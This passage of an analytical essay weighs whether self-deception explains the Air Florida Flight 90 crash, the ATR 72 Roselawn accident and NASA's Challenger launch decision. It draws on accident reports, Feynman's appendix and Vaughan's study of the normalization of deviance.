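The third rival explanation is the authority gradient, the difference in rank that makes a junior person reluctant to contradict a senior one. Only the captain could reject a take-off. The NTSB thought Pettit might have prompted him to reject this one by being more assertive, and the case became a standard example in courses on crew communication. When Pettit asked whether to do anything special on the slushy runway, Wheaton gave a reply that a textbook cited by Galison interprets as mocking.

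Robert Buck, a 747 pilot whom Galison quotes, strongly disagreed. He thought almost any pilot listening to the tape would hear two men trying to work out what was happening. Pettit was known to be assertive, Buck said, and would have spoken up loudly if he had wanted to stop. People who knew Pettit told the NTSB much the same, with the qualification that he would speak up if he knew "something specific" was wrong. On the runway he had only a vague suspicion. Galison suggests that Pettit may have meant it literally when he said "I don't know". If so, neither a fear of looking cowardly nor the captain's rank is needed to explain why he stopped objecting.

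### The four questions applied to Flight 90

Warnings clearly arrived. Both pilots could see snow on the wings, and Pettit voiced his doubts about the instruments in time.

The crew also had a motive to dismiss the snow, because going back for more de-icing would have meant losing their place in the queue and probably waiting again. They had much less reason to dismiss a problem with the engines, because their lives depended on the thrust. They were still under some pressure to go, since the controller had told them to take off without delay and another plane was about to land behind them.

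The pilots probably held unwelcome evidence about the snow to a stricter standard. They had almost 50 minutes to think about it, and the NTSB believes that they were reassured by seeing other planes depart safely, though those departures were poor evidence about a plane with different snow on its wings. Wheaton's reply about the instruments is weaker evidence of this double standard. A speed of 80 knots cannot show that the thrust is right unless one also considers how long the plane took to reach it, but a confused man with a few seconds to answer might easily pick the wrong number.

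Wheaton kept close behind another jet so that its exhaust would clear the snow from his wings. This probably made matters worse, because hot exhaust can turn loose snow into slush that freezes. Staying close shows that he knew about the snow and thought it worth removing, but not that he thought it could kill him. He also told Pettit that the exhaust would de-ice his windshield but that he didn't know about his wings, which sounds more like suspicion than knowledge.

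There is thus a reasonable case that the crew were self-deceived, in Mele's sense, about the snow. The case is weaker for the 27 seconds on the runway, although Trivers and Newton begin with them and emphasize them most.

Kurzban objected that the captain's optimism could not have helped him by deceiving anyone else. Trivers and Newton do identify someone he might have deceived: they say that Wheaton kept conveying to Pettit that this was a routine flight. Pettit seemed to believe this for a moment, when he said "maybe it is". But Wheaton gained nothing by persuading him. Any advantage would have to come from earlier occasions when a confident manner had impressed colleagues, and Trivers and Newton only imagine those. Flight 90 may be an example of self-deception, but it does not show that self-deception exists to deceive others.

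### Moving the blame between people and machines

Galison argues that accident investigators are always torn between two kinds of explanation. They can list many conditions that were each necessary for the crash, or they can concentrate on one person, part or mistake. They can also recast a technical cause as a human one, or the reverse. A misleading gauge can be traced to the people who designed it, and a pilot's failure to notice something can be attributed to a machine that didn't make it noticeable.

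The NTSB blamed the crash of Flight 90 mostly on the crew, especially the captain. The Miami Herald reported that Air Florida's lawyer called the decision to take off "prudent" and blamed the design of the 737. The airline faced millions of dollars in lawsuits, so it had an obvious reason to prefer that explanation. Trivers and Newton went further than the NTSB and looked for the main cause in the captain's mind.

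Trivers and Newton left out much of the NTSB's evidence about institutions. Since 1970, airlines had been reporting 737s that pitched up or rolled abruptly after take-off in icy weather. Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had only advised pilots in response. In 1981 the British regulator proposed to ban some flap settings for cold-weather take-offs, and Boeing objected. Six days before the crash, an internal Boeing document proposed modifying the wing heaters so that crews could use them on the ground, and the NTSB thought the company should have done this sooner.

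The FAA had also dropped a proposal that might have alerted the crew to their low thrust. In the early 1970s, the NTSB had urged the agency to install distance markers along runways and to have pilots check how quickly they gained speed. The FAA withdrew the plan for markers in 1977 after opposition from across the industry.

### The ATR and its regulators

In *The Folly of Fools*, Trivers uses the crash of an ATR 72, a propeller airliner built by a Franco-Italian company, to examine industry's influence on the FAA. On 31 October 1994, American Eagle Flight 4184 was circling in icing conditions over Roselawn, Indiana, waiting to land at Chicago. Its ice protection was working, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Hazardous Ice*. When the copilot raised the flaps during a descent to 8,000 feet, the right wing stalled, the autopilot disconnected, and the plane rolled into a dive. All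 68 people aboard died.

ATRs clear ice from their wings with boots, rubber strips along the front edge that inflate to crack the ice off. In freezing drizzle, ice can form a ridge behind the boots, out of their reach. The ridge disturbs the air flowing over the aileron, the hinged panel that makes the plane roll. The air may then pull the aileron to one side instead of pushing it back to neutral, and the plane can roll before the pilots understand what is happening.

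Trivers gives the case the heading "Ice Overpowers the Pilots; Airlines Overpower the FAA". The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996) only partly supports the second half. The board listed the FAA's inadequate oversight of the ATR as a contributing factor, but put more of the blame on the manufacturer and the French regulator. As Galison summarizes the findings, ATR had not told airlines enough about how freezing precipitation could affect control of the plane, and the French regulator had not given the FAA adequate information about earlier incidents and accidents in ice. An ATR 42, a smaller model, had crashed in icing conditions in Italy in 1987, killing 37 people. To the extent that the FAA did not receive the warnings, it was unaware of the danger, and airline pressure is not needed to explain its inaction.

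France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, disagreed with the Americans and blamed the crew for staying in freezing drizzle, outside the conditions the plane was certified for, and for flying at a speed and flap setting that the manual did not allow. The BEA conceded that nobody, including itself, the NTSB, the manufacturer and both regulators, had foreseen the exact mechanism. But it said that the airline and its crews had received warnings that such ice might cause the autopilot to disconnect and the plane to roll. If that is correct, people who could have avoided the danger knew what might happen without understanding the mechanism.

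Galison observes that the Americans found a technological failure where the French found a human one, and that each side criticized the other country's regulator. He does not decide between the two agencies, and both criticisms may have been right. Still, investigators have their own interests, which can influence an accident report before anyone searches it for signs of self-deception. The NTSB revised seven of its findings in 2002.

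The FAA's actions after the crash give Trivers some support. On 9 December 1994, more than five weeks after the accident, it barred ATRs from flying in known or forecast icing conditions. It lifted the ban on 11 January, in the middle of winter (Flight Safety Foundation, 1996). Airlines had to adopt new training and procedures, but they could resume flights in icing conditions before fitting larger de-icing boots. The FAA may have been making a concession to the airlines, or its officials may have judged in good faith that the new procedures were enough.

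Even if the airlines did overpower the FAA, that would not mean the agency deceived itself. A regulator that understands a danger but gives in to pressure is knowingly failing in its duty. The official findings on the FAA's oversight do not establish that its officials had convinced themselves the ATR was safe.

### Other flights

Trivers's chapter covers several other air accidents, and self-deception is a more plausible explanation for some than for others. In 2006, a business jet collided with an airliner over the Amazon, killing all 154 people on the airliner. The business jet's transponder, which should have made it visible to the airliner's collision-warning system, was not transmitting, and inattention is enough to explain why the jet's crew had not noticed.

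On Aeroflot Flight 593 in 1994, the captain let his teenage son sit at the controls, and the boy unknowingly disengaged part of the autopilot. All 75 people aboard died. The captain was surely overconfident, but nobody had warned him that the autopilot could partly disengage in this way.

EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic in 1999 with 217 people aboard. The NTSB attributed the crash to the relief first officer's actions at the controls, while Egyptian investigators blamed a mechanical failure. The Egyptian investigators clearly had an audience to persuade, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether they were deceiving themselves or deliberately defending the airline's reputation.

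In 2010 a Polish government plane crashed in fog near Smolensk in Russia, killing President Lech Kaczyński and 95 others. Trivers emphasizes the role of the head of the Polish air force, who was aboard. If his presence discouraged the pilots from turning away, the authority gradient may explain the crash better than any belief that landing was safe.

Trivers also asks whether a lack of self-deception can save a flight. Galison's account of United Airlines Flight 232 suggests how it might. In 1989 an engine failure destroyed all three of the plane's hydraulic systems, and Captain Al Haynes told an instructor who came to help, "We don't have any controls." Together they steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 185 of the 296 people aboard survived a crash landing in Iowa. But Haynes hardly had a chance to deceive himself, because the plane was already rolling over when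 he acted, whereas Wheaton's plane seemed to be working until it left the ground.

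## The Challenger launch decision

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right-hand booster. Captain Wheaton had 27 seconds on the runway to make sense of his first officer's doubts on Flight 90, but the people in charge of the space shuttle's boosters had more than eight years to deal with the joint's problems. Their memos, test reports and sworn testimony record what they did in that time. The fullest account of the decision to launch is the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. William Rogers, a former secretary of state, chaired the commission.

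### The joint and its seals

The shuttle took off with a solid-fuel booster rocket on each side of its main tank. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, made the boosters in steel segments in Utah, and crews in Florida stacked and connected the segments at what NASA called field joints. In each joint, the edge of one segment slotted into the edge of the next, and two rubber O-rings, about a quarter of an inch thick and 37 feet around, closed the gap between the metal surfaces. Putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. At ignition, gas would push on the putty, which would compress the air in front of it, and the air would force the first ring, called the primary, into the gap. If the primary failed, a secondary ring would seal the gap in the same way. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch either ring.

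Each joint was stiffer than the walls around it, so the walls bulged under pressure and the gap in the joint widened, although Thiokol had calculated that it would narrow. The rubber O-ring then had to spring outward fast enough to stay in contact with the metal as it moved away. In a lecture on the accident, Feynman (1987) recalled that when Thiokol asked an O-ring manufacturer for advice, the company replied that O-rings weren't meant to be used that way.

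Cold rubber springs back slowly. In 1985 Thiokol squeezed a ring between two plates and drew the plates apart about as fast as the joint opened. At 100°F the ring kept touching the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes.

Whether a booster joint sealed depended on the first 600 milliseconds after ignition. Thiokol thought the secondary ring would work as a backup for the first 170 milliseconds, less reliably until 330 milliseconds, and hardly at all after that. The secondary ring would probably contain the gas if the primary leaked immediately, but if the primary leaked slightly later, the joint might have no seal at all.

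### Warnings from 1977 to 1985

Thiokol discovered the widening gap in 1977, when it filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing. The joint opened by up to 52 thousandths of an inch. Thiokol's engineers did not believe this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, disagreed. Marshall managed the boosters, and Ray wrote that October that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo.

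In December 1982 Marshall finally accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened. It changed the joint's classification from 1R, for a part with a backup, to 1, for a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver the following March, less than a week before the next launch. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol still treated the secondary ring as a backup in all but the worst cases. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who had written the justification for flying with one working seal, told the commission's staff that he had been "hoping for 1R".

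The shuttle returned from its second flight, in November 1981, with a primary O-ring that hot gas had eroded to a depth of 53 thousandths of an inch. Nobody mentioned this at the readiness review for the third flight. Damage became common starting with the tenth flight, in February 1984, when Marshall began testing every field joint for leaks with air at 200 pounds per square inch instead of 50 or 100. The higher pressure ensured that the test checked the ring and not just the putty, but it also blew holes in the putty that could let jets of hot gas reach the ring. Thiokol and Marshall both understood this and kept the higher pressure. Inspectors found damage in the field joints after one of the first nine flights and six of the next 15.

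Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 90 thousandths of an inch from an O-ring, and a ring missing 95 thousandths had sealed in the laboratory. Marshall concluded that erosion was no reason to stop flying, although the margin was only about 5 percent.

On 24 January 1985 a shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F, the lowest temperature so far. Soot got past the primary rings in two field joints, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely and that the next flight could have them too, but called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". Its analysis was 18 pages long when Marshall's managers reviewed it, but the version that reached headquarters on 21 February was one page long and did not mention temperature.

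That April, a primary ring never sealed in a nozzle joint, which connects the booster to its exhaust nozzle. The ring lost 171 thousandths of an inch, when the latest model had predicted 70 at most. The secondary ring held, but gas had begun to erode it too. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint, which meant that the shuttle should not fly until someone had solved the problem or shown that it would not recur. He then waived it for six consecutive flights. He explained that the earlier leak test on the nozzle had been too weak to reveal a bad ring, and that Marshall now tested those joints at 200 pounds as well. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the commission, suggested to him that if the analysis had been wrong about the nozzle joint, he should have doubted it for the field joint too.

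In a memo of 31 July 1985, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president that a seal failure in a field joint could kill a crew. On 19 August, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every case of seal damage. In their briefing paper, they called the lack of a good secondary seal "most critical" but also concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Feynman noticed the contradiction when NASA showed him the paper after the accident. He asked what analysis supported the conclusion that flying was safe, and learned that it was a computer model of burning rubber.

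In October Robert Ebeling, who managed the team that handled the boosters' ignition system, began a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!" In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, though nobody had fixed it. Rogers asked Brian Russell, who had written the first draft of the request, why anyone would close the problem then. Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, the system's staff recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that this was a mistake.

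### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The forecast for the morning of the launch was 26°F. When Ebeling heard how cold it would get, he called Thiokol's engineers together, and that evening they presented their concerns by telephone to Marshall and to the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. The Rogers Commission listed 34 participants in the call.

Boisjoly argued that cold would delay the primary O-ring's sealing, perhaps until the secondary could no longer take over. He compared a cold ring to a brick being pushed into a crack, and a warm one to a sponge. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly, who had inspected the joints from both flights, replied that far more soot had got through on the cold flight. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended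 not launching below 53°F.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the contractor's advice but would not recommend launching against it. Mulloy objected that no rule set a minimum temperature for the joints, and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch after 24 successful flights. He also made a remark about having to wait until April, which he later complained was quoted out of context. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes to confer in private.

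The break lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room in Utah, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they were getting nowhere. Mason then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst previous case and still seal, and that the secondary would seal if the primary did not. When the call resumed, Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

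Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, had kept arguing with Mulloy during the break. He doubted that the whole booster was fit to fly even at 40°F, and said he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. Around 11:30 that night, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme. They discussed ice on the launch pad and the risk of losing the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, but not the O-rings. Aldrich and three other senior launch officials told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

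Lund said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had shifted. In all his previous dealings with Marshall, he had been expected to show that the booster was ready. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and he could not prove that the motor would fail. Boisjoly remembered the meeting the same way. Similarly, the next morning Rockwell, the main contractor for the orbiter, said it could not assure NASA that the ice on the pad was safe. NASA went ahead, and the commission commented that NASA seemed to want proof of danger instead of proof of safety. The evidence about cold joints was too thin to prove that the motor would fail or that it was safe, so the decision depended largely on which side had to prove its case.

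### The flights left out of the comparison

Thiokol could have made a better case from the records it already had. According to the Rogers Commission, managers that night compared only the flights that had returned with damage. Seven had damage to the field joints, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. This list left out the 17 flights without damage, all at 66°F or above, so it could not show how often cold flights were damaged compared with warm ones. Among the damaged flights alone, damage appeared at almost any temperature, and the flight at 75°F seemed to refute the idea that cold was to blame.

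| Joint temperature | Flights | With field-joint damage | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 | 15% |

Suppose that temperature made no difference and the seven cases of damage fell at random among the 24 flights. The coldest flight would then have had a 7 in 24 chance of being among them. If it was, the next coldest had a 6 in 23 chance, and so on. The chance that all four cold flights were damaged is

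7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.0033, or about 1 in 304.

This overstates the case a little, since we drew the line between cold and warm after seeing the results. The 17 flights counted as undamaged also include one whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them, but leaving it out changes the figure only to 1 in 253. A more serious problem is that all four cold flights came after Marshall raised the pressure of the leak test, and the higher pressure itself caused damage. But the pressure alone does not explain the pattern, because six of the 15 flights tested at the higher pressure had damage, and the chance that those six would include all four cold flights is 1 in 91.

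The pattern is much weaker if we also count damage to the nozzle joints. Damage then appears on 14 flights, including ten of the 20 warm ones, and the probability of the same split arising by chance rises to about 1 in 11. The count for field joints alone is the relevant one, because a field joint failure destroyed Challenger, but an analyst working the night before the launch would have had to decide to separate the two kinds of joint.

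Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, fitted a statistical curve to data from shuttle flights before the Challenger accident. They estimated that the field joints had at least a 13 percent chance of failing catastrophically at 31°F, the joint temperature at launch, and about a 2 percent chance at 60°F. The 13 percent figure is uncertain because they had to extend the curve 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. Still, even a rough version of that estimate would have given a manager who accepted it a strong reason to wait for a warmer day.

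The omission of the 17 flights looks like an ordinary statistical mistake that both sides made, rather than an attempt by managers to avoid seeing the answer, although it helped the side that wanted to launch. The commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had ever analysed the full record. Boisjoly and his colleagues had good reason to want a chart that showed the effect of cold, but they did not produce one either. They proposed a limit of 53°F, the temperature of the flight with the worst soot, whereas the full record would have suggested a limit of about 65°F.

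### Feynman on the odds of disaster

The managers were also very optimistic about the shuttle as a whole. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by managers. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

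Past flights gave the engineers' figure some support. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for a mature design and a little under 1 in 100 possible with special care. The shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials answered that the rockets in that count carried no people, and that because the shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

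Engineers disagreed with each other, as well as with managers, about the risk of main engine failure. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at Marshall said 1 in 300. Feynman later asked three engineers and their manager, Judson Lovingood, to write down their estimates. The engineers all answered about 1 in 200. Lovingood at first described how NASA determined reliability, then said "100 percent", and under further questioning settled on a failure chance of 1 in 100,000.

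Yet on the eve of the launch, Lovingood had taken Thiokol's warning seriously enough to tell Reinartz that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted, and to suggest alerting Aldrich. He may have believed in 1 in 100,000 as a general figure without applying it to a particular fault, or he may have given the answer he thought a manager should give. Feynman's test cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it is weaker evidence of a sincere false belief than it first appears.

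The shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost two vehicles with their crews, Challenger and Columbia, or one loss per 67.5 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been 39 percent. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million. The true risk surely changed over the years, partly because NASA redesigned the joint after Challenger, but no plausible adjustment for such changes would make the managers' figure credible.

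Feynman also criticized the claim that the O-rings had a "safety factor" of three. Officials had noted that the erosion in January 1985 reached only a third of the ring's radius, and that in tests a ring failed only when cut to its full radius. But a bridge with a safety factor of three can carry three times the expected load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the normal load, the design has failed. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, and nobody understood why they eroded more on some flights than on others. The model that predicted the erosion could not make up for this lack of understanding, since some of the data behind it were twice the values on the fitted curve and some were half.

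He found that standards had slipped in much the same way with the engines. NASA's original rule allowed a part to be used for half the time that two samples had run without failure. For certain turbine blades, NASA eventually allowed 1,375 seconds of use, the shortest running time after which inspectors had found cracks. It then stopped counting a crack as a failure unless the blade broke completely.

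Feynman saw no sign of the gradual self-deception he had found elsewhere in the group that checked the shuttle's flight software. The group maintained its standards. A separate team tested each program as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found at that stage as very serious.

### Why the managers believed it: Feynman's conjecture

In the appendix, Feynman offered two possible reasons for the managers' figure. They may have been trying to assure the government of NASA's perfection so that funding would continue, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they hardly communicated with their engineers. The first would be deliberate exaggeration and the second honest ignorance, so neither is self-deception as it stands.

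His 1987 lecture combined the two, using much the same history of NASA that Trivers relies on. In his account, engineers knew that the agency's claims for the shuttle were impossible. Its leaders knew, somehow, that they had exaggerated, and preferred not to hear about the engineers' difficulties because then they could be more "honest" with Congress. This theory of strategic ignorance leaves open how much the leaders had already heard and how much they kept themselves from hearing.

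Feynman called his explanation "only a theory" and said many people had explained to him why it was wrong, although he had forgotten their explanations. He produced no memo or witness to show that any leader had avoided bad news for the sake of Congress. He also said the exaggerations were obvious enough that various organizations wrote reports trying to alert Congress to them.

The need to persuade outsiders cannot by itself explain why booster managers fooled themselves, because the software group belonged to the same agency and depended on the same Congress for money, yet looked hard for its own mistakes. The software group had a separate team whose job was to find fault, and this may have mattered more than what NASA told Congress.

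### Checking Trivers's account

Trivers presents this conjecture as Feynman's conclusion. He has some support, because Feynman wrote in the appendix, when discussing the erosion model, that officials "fooled themselves" into thinking they understood the problem. But several details that Trivers adds do not match the record.

His most important claim is that staff in NASA's "Safety Unit" excluded the 17 undamaged flights as irrelevant to prevent themselves from seeing the effect of temperature. The Rogers Commission attributes the faulty comparison to the managers who discussed the launch, and does not say it was deliberate. The commission called its chapter on NASA's safety staff "The Silent Safety Program" and criticized their absence from critical discussions. None of the 34 people listed for the teleconference had a safety title. The quality staff did play a part by marking the O-ring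 problem as closed, but according to Mulloy this was a clerical error.

A safety office that invented excuses would be a good example of an organization deceiving itself, but this office had no need to invent any because nobody consulted it. Managers might still have left it out because they did not want to hear from it, but that would be strategic ignorance and would need separate evidence.

Trivers is right that officials claimed a threefold safety margin, though again the claim came from managers and engineers on the booster project. He also says that gas had burned a third of the way through a ring, but the erosion was a third of the ring's radius, or about a sixth of its thickness. He says the shuttle would have blown up if the gas had gone all the way through, but when a primary ring in a nozzle joint failed completely in April 1985, the secondary ring saved the flight. He is more accurate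 about the circular argument that crewed flight was safe because it had to be, which Feynman found in a document that NASA's Johnson Space Center had prepared for a safety analysis.

Thiokol's engineers discussed the launch the evening before the flight and took no vote, although Trivers writes that "all 12 engineers at Thiokol" voted against it that morning. About ten engineers joined the private discussion, according to the Rogers Commission, and Boisjoly testified that nobody polled him. He thought the first recommendation against launching was unanimous, and he heard no engineer speak in favour of the launch before or after the break. But only he and Thompson kept up strong opposition, and some colleagues later said they would support the decision. Ebeling agreed with the objectors but did not confront the managers that night, and said ten years later that he should have done more, according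 to the Online Ethics Center.

Trivers's argument survives these corrections, because engineers did know of a danger that the highest launch officials did not. But his errors make NASA look more like a single mind that hides the truth from itself, with a department devoted to denial and a unanimous opinion that was suppressed. The record shows a more ordinary dispute, in which the managers who overruled the engineers had heard their objections at length.

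At least one warning did reach the leaders. Headquarters received the detailed briefing of August 1985, which the commission judged contained enough to require repairs before the next flight. The briefing also came with a recommendation to keep flying.

### The four questions applied to Challenger

Mulloy, Reinartz, Hardy and the four Thiokol managers clearly heard the warning about cold, but it did not reach Aldrich or his superior, Jesse Moore, who gave the final approval. Judging by that night's evidence, Aldrich and Moore were uninformed rather than self-deceived. The commission thought the two would very probably have stopped the launch if they had known everything.

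The managers who did receive the warning had motives to dismiss it. Thiokol depended on NASA for a contract initially worth an estimated $800 million, and Boisjoly had warned in July that NASA might turn to a competitor if the company did not fix the seals. The commission concluded that Thiokol changed its recommendation to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had affected him much, but Boisjoly believed that his managers were under great pressure. At Marshall, Mulloy worried that a rule might delay launches for months. Such production pressure gives people a reason to wish that a warning were mistaken, but it can also lead them to take a risk knowingly.

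The clearest sign of self-deception is the managers' double standard for evidence. They asked Boisjoly for numbers and proof of failure, but Mulloy supported launching by citing two tests at 30°F in which a ring had sealed in a test device that was not an actual joint. Thiokol's managers counted on the secondary ring, which NASA had officially stopped considering a reliable backup. For years, both organizations had raised the amount of erosion they would accept each time a flight returned with more. The commission concluded that they did so apparently because they "got away with it last time".

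Part of this has innocent explanations. Boisjoly's evidence was incomplete, and a good engineer would have asked about the flight at 75°F. Hardy thought the discussion was much like those before other launches, where hard questions were normal. But in those discussions, the hard questions had been for those who wanted to fly. It is hard to see why the burden of proof would have shifted that evening unless the recommendation not to launch was unwelcome.

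The evidence that anyone secretly knew the joint would fail is weak. Mulloy's call to Aldrich looks suspicious because he mentioned the parachutes but not the two-hour argument about the seals. He testified that the matter was for his level to handle and that Thiokol had resolved it. The commission was troubled by what it saw as a tendency at Marshall to keep serious problems to itself, but people can do that without planning to deceive anyone. Hardy said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, which suggests that he would have accepted a delay.

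*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the commission's view that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. If they knew, they knowingly risked other people's lives. If they only should have known, they may have deceived themselves, or they may have followed accepted procedures in good faith, as Vaughan argues. The double standard makes self-deception in Mele's sense the more likely explanation for the managers on the teleconference. It does not confirm Trivers's explanation of why they deceived themselves, because they had to satisfy a customer and their own superiors that night, and nobody on the line was trying to persuade Congress.

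## Vaughan's archival study and the normalization of deviance

Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger launch in 1986 because she thought it was a case of misconduct. She was writing a book that compared corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence, and she wanted to add a complex organization that was not run for profit. She theorized that competition and scarcity push organizations to break rules, that their structure gives them the opportunity, and that regulators fail to deter them. NASA, as the Rogers Commission described it, seemed to fit. She planned a single chapter, but the study became a 500-page book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), in which she argued that managers and engineers had followed the rules and made a disastrous mistake.

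### How the archive changed her mind

Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes how she did the research, including her mistakes. The National Archives held more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents from the investigation, along with transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 percent of the interviewees had never testified before the commission. Vaughan worked through the decisions in chronological order to see how each one looked to people who did not know what would happen. She put off interviewing the five key NASA managers until 1992, when she knew enough to ask them new questions.

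Vaughan had picked the three most controversial rule violations for close study. In the 13th month, the turning point in her research, she found that NASA's staff had followed the agency's rules in each case. One case was the launch constraint that Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, waived for six flights in a row. Commission members were angry because they took "waive" to mean "ignore". Vaughan found that in NASA's procedures, a constraint ensured that a problem got an extra review before launch, and a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after that review. Mulloy therefore did not break the rule, but the rule was a weak safeguard because it permitted six exceptions for the same unrepaired joint.

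The words "acceptable risk" had misled the commission in a similar way. Feynman was astonished to find them on the booster charts and compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle. They came from a 1981 document in which NASA acknowledged that some risk would remain after engineers had done everything they could. The document required engineers to judge before each flight whether they could accept that risk, so those who wrote "acceptable risk" were completing a required step.

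Vaughan thinks the commission went wrong partly because it had only three months and knew the outcome. Of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference, it called only the seven who had opposed the launch.

### Why she rejected knowing wrongdoing

Vaughan came to reject the view that "amorally calculating" managers understood that the launch was dangerous and went ahead to keep to the schedule. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997), an article for wildland firefighters, she lists some of the evidence against it. Every launch had a morning and an afternoon window, and the forecast for that afternoon was between 40 and 50°F. A manager who privately believed that the cold would destroy the shuttle could have waited a few hours. Waiting would not have satisfied the engineers, since even 50°F was below Thiokol's proposed limit of 53°F, but it would have been an easy way to reduce the danger.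 NASA also never allowed outside communication with a crew in its first 48 hours in orbit, which counts against the rumour that it wanted the crew in orbit in time to talk to President Reagan during his State of the Union address.

NASA was also willing to postpone launches. It had delayed this one three times and the previous one seven times. The Thiokol engineers who objected the night before the launch had prepared the risk assessments for earlier flights, in which they repeatedly recommended that NASA accept the risk and fly.

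This is good evidence against a knowing gamble. It is much weaker evidence against self-deception, because a manager who has talked himself into believing that a launch is safe would not wait for the afternoon either. Vaughan framed the choice as misconduct or mistake, and self-deception does not fit neatly into either.

### How a danger becomes normal

Vaughan found that managers and engineers went through the same sequence launch after launch.

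1. A booster comes back with an anomaly, such as an eroded O-ring, and engineers treat it as a possible sign of danger.
2. They analyse what caused it and how bad it could get.
3. They conclude that the joint will still work, and officially classify the damage as an acceptable risk.
4. The shuttle flies again and returns safely.
5. The earlier judgment becomes the baseline against which they assess the next anomaly.

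The first decision to accept damage mattered most, because the designers had expected none and were giving up the only limit that came from the design itself. One manager compared this to losing one's virginity and told Vaughan, "You can't go back." After that, each decision was a small step from the last and looked reasonable by itself. Vaughan calls the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment" and the process the normalization of deviance. The "deviance" is the joint's departure from its predicted performance, which people came to regard as normal.

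The flaw in the reasoning is easiest to see in the fourth step, where a safe return seems to confirm the analysis. Before Challenger, seven flights came back with damaged field joints. If each had carried a one in ten chance of losing the shuttle, the probability of all seven returning would still have been 0.9^7, or about 48 percent. The group could easily have greatly underestimated the risk and seen the same record.

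### Mixed, weak and routine signals

Vaughan argues that the accumulating damage alarmed people less than might be expected because each warning reached them alongside other information that made it less frightening.

Some signals were mixed, meaning a bad sign was followed by good ones. Engineers would find damage, trace it to a specific cause, which could be as small as a piece of lint on an O-ring, and correct it. Several flights without damage would then suggest that the correction had worked.

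Other warning signs were weak because they were hard to interpret or seemed unlikely to recur. The January 1985 flight, launched after three nights on the pad at around 20°F, had the worst damage up to that time. Engineers suspected the cold but could not prove it was responsible, and they did not expect another such cold spell in Florida. Roger Boisjoly, who later led the opposition to the launch, recalled "no scramble to get temperature data".

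By mid-1985 the signals had become routine, with erosion appearing on every flight if nozzle joints are included. The engineers attributed this to their stronger leak test. Vaughan says erosion was occurring just as they had predicted, so more of it reassured them that they understood the joint.

That last claim is too generous, because the nozzle ring's failure in April 1985 far exceeded the model's prediction and was a strong signal. Vaughan's categories explain well why people overlooked the cold, but less well why they kept trusting the model after it failed so badly.

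### The culture of production and structural secrecy

The cycle of decisions is the first of three layers in Vaughan's explanation. The second, which she calls the culture of production, concerns the pressures that kept the cycle going. NASA had won approval for the shuttle by telling Congress that it would largely pay for itself, so the agency's funding depended on frequent launches. NASA declared the shuttle "operational" after the fourth flight, as if testing were over.

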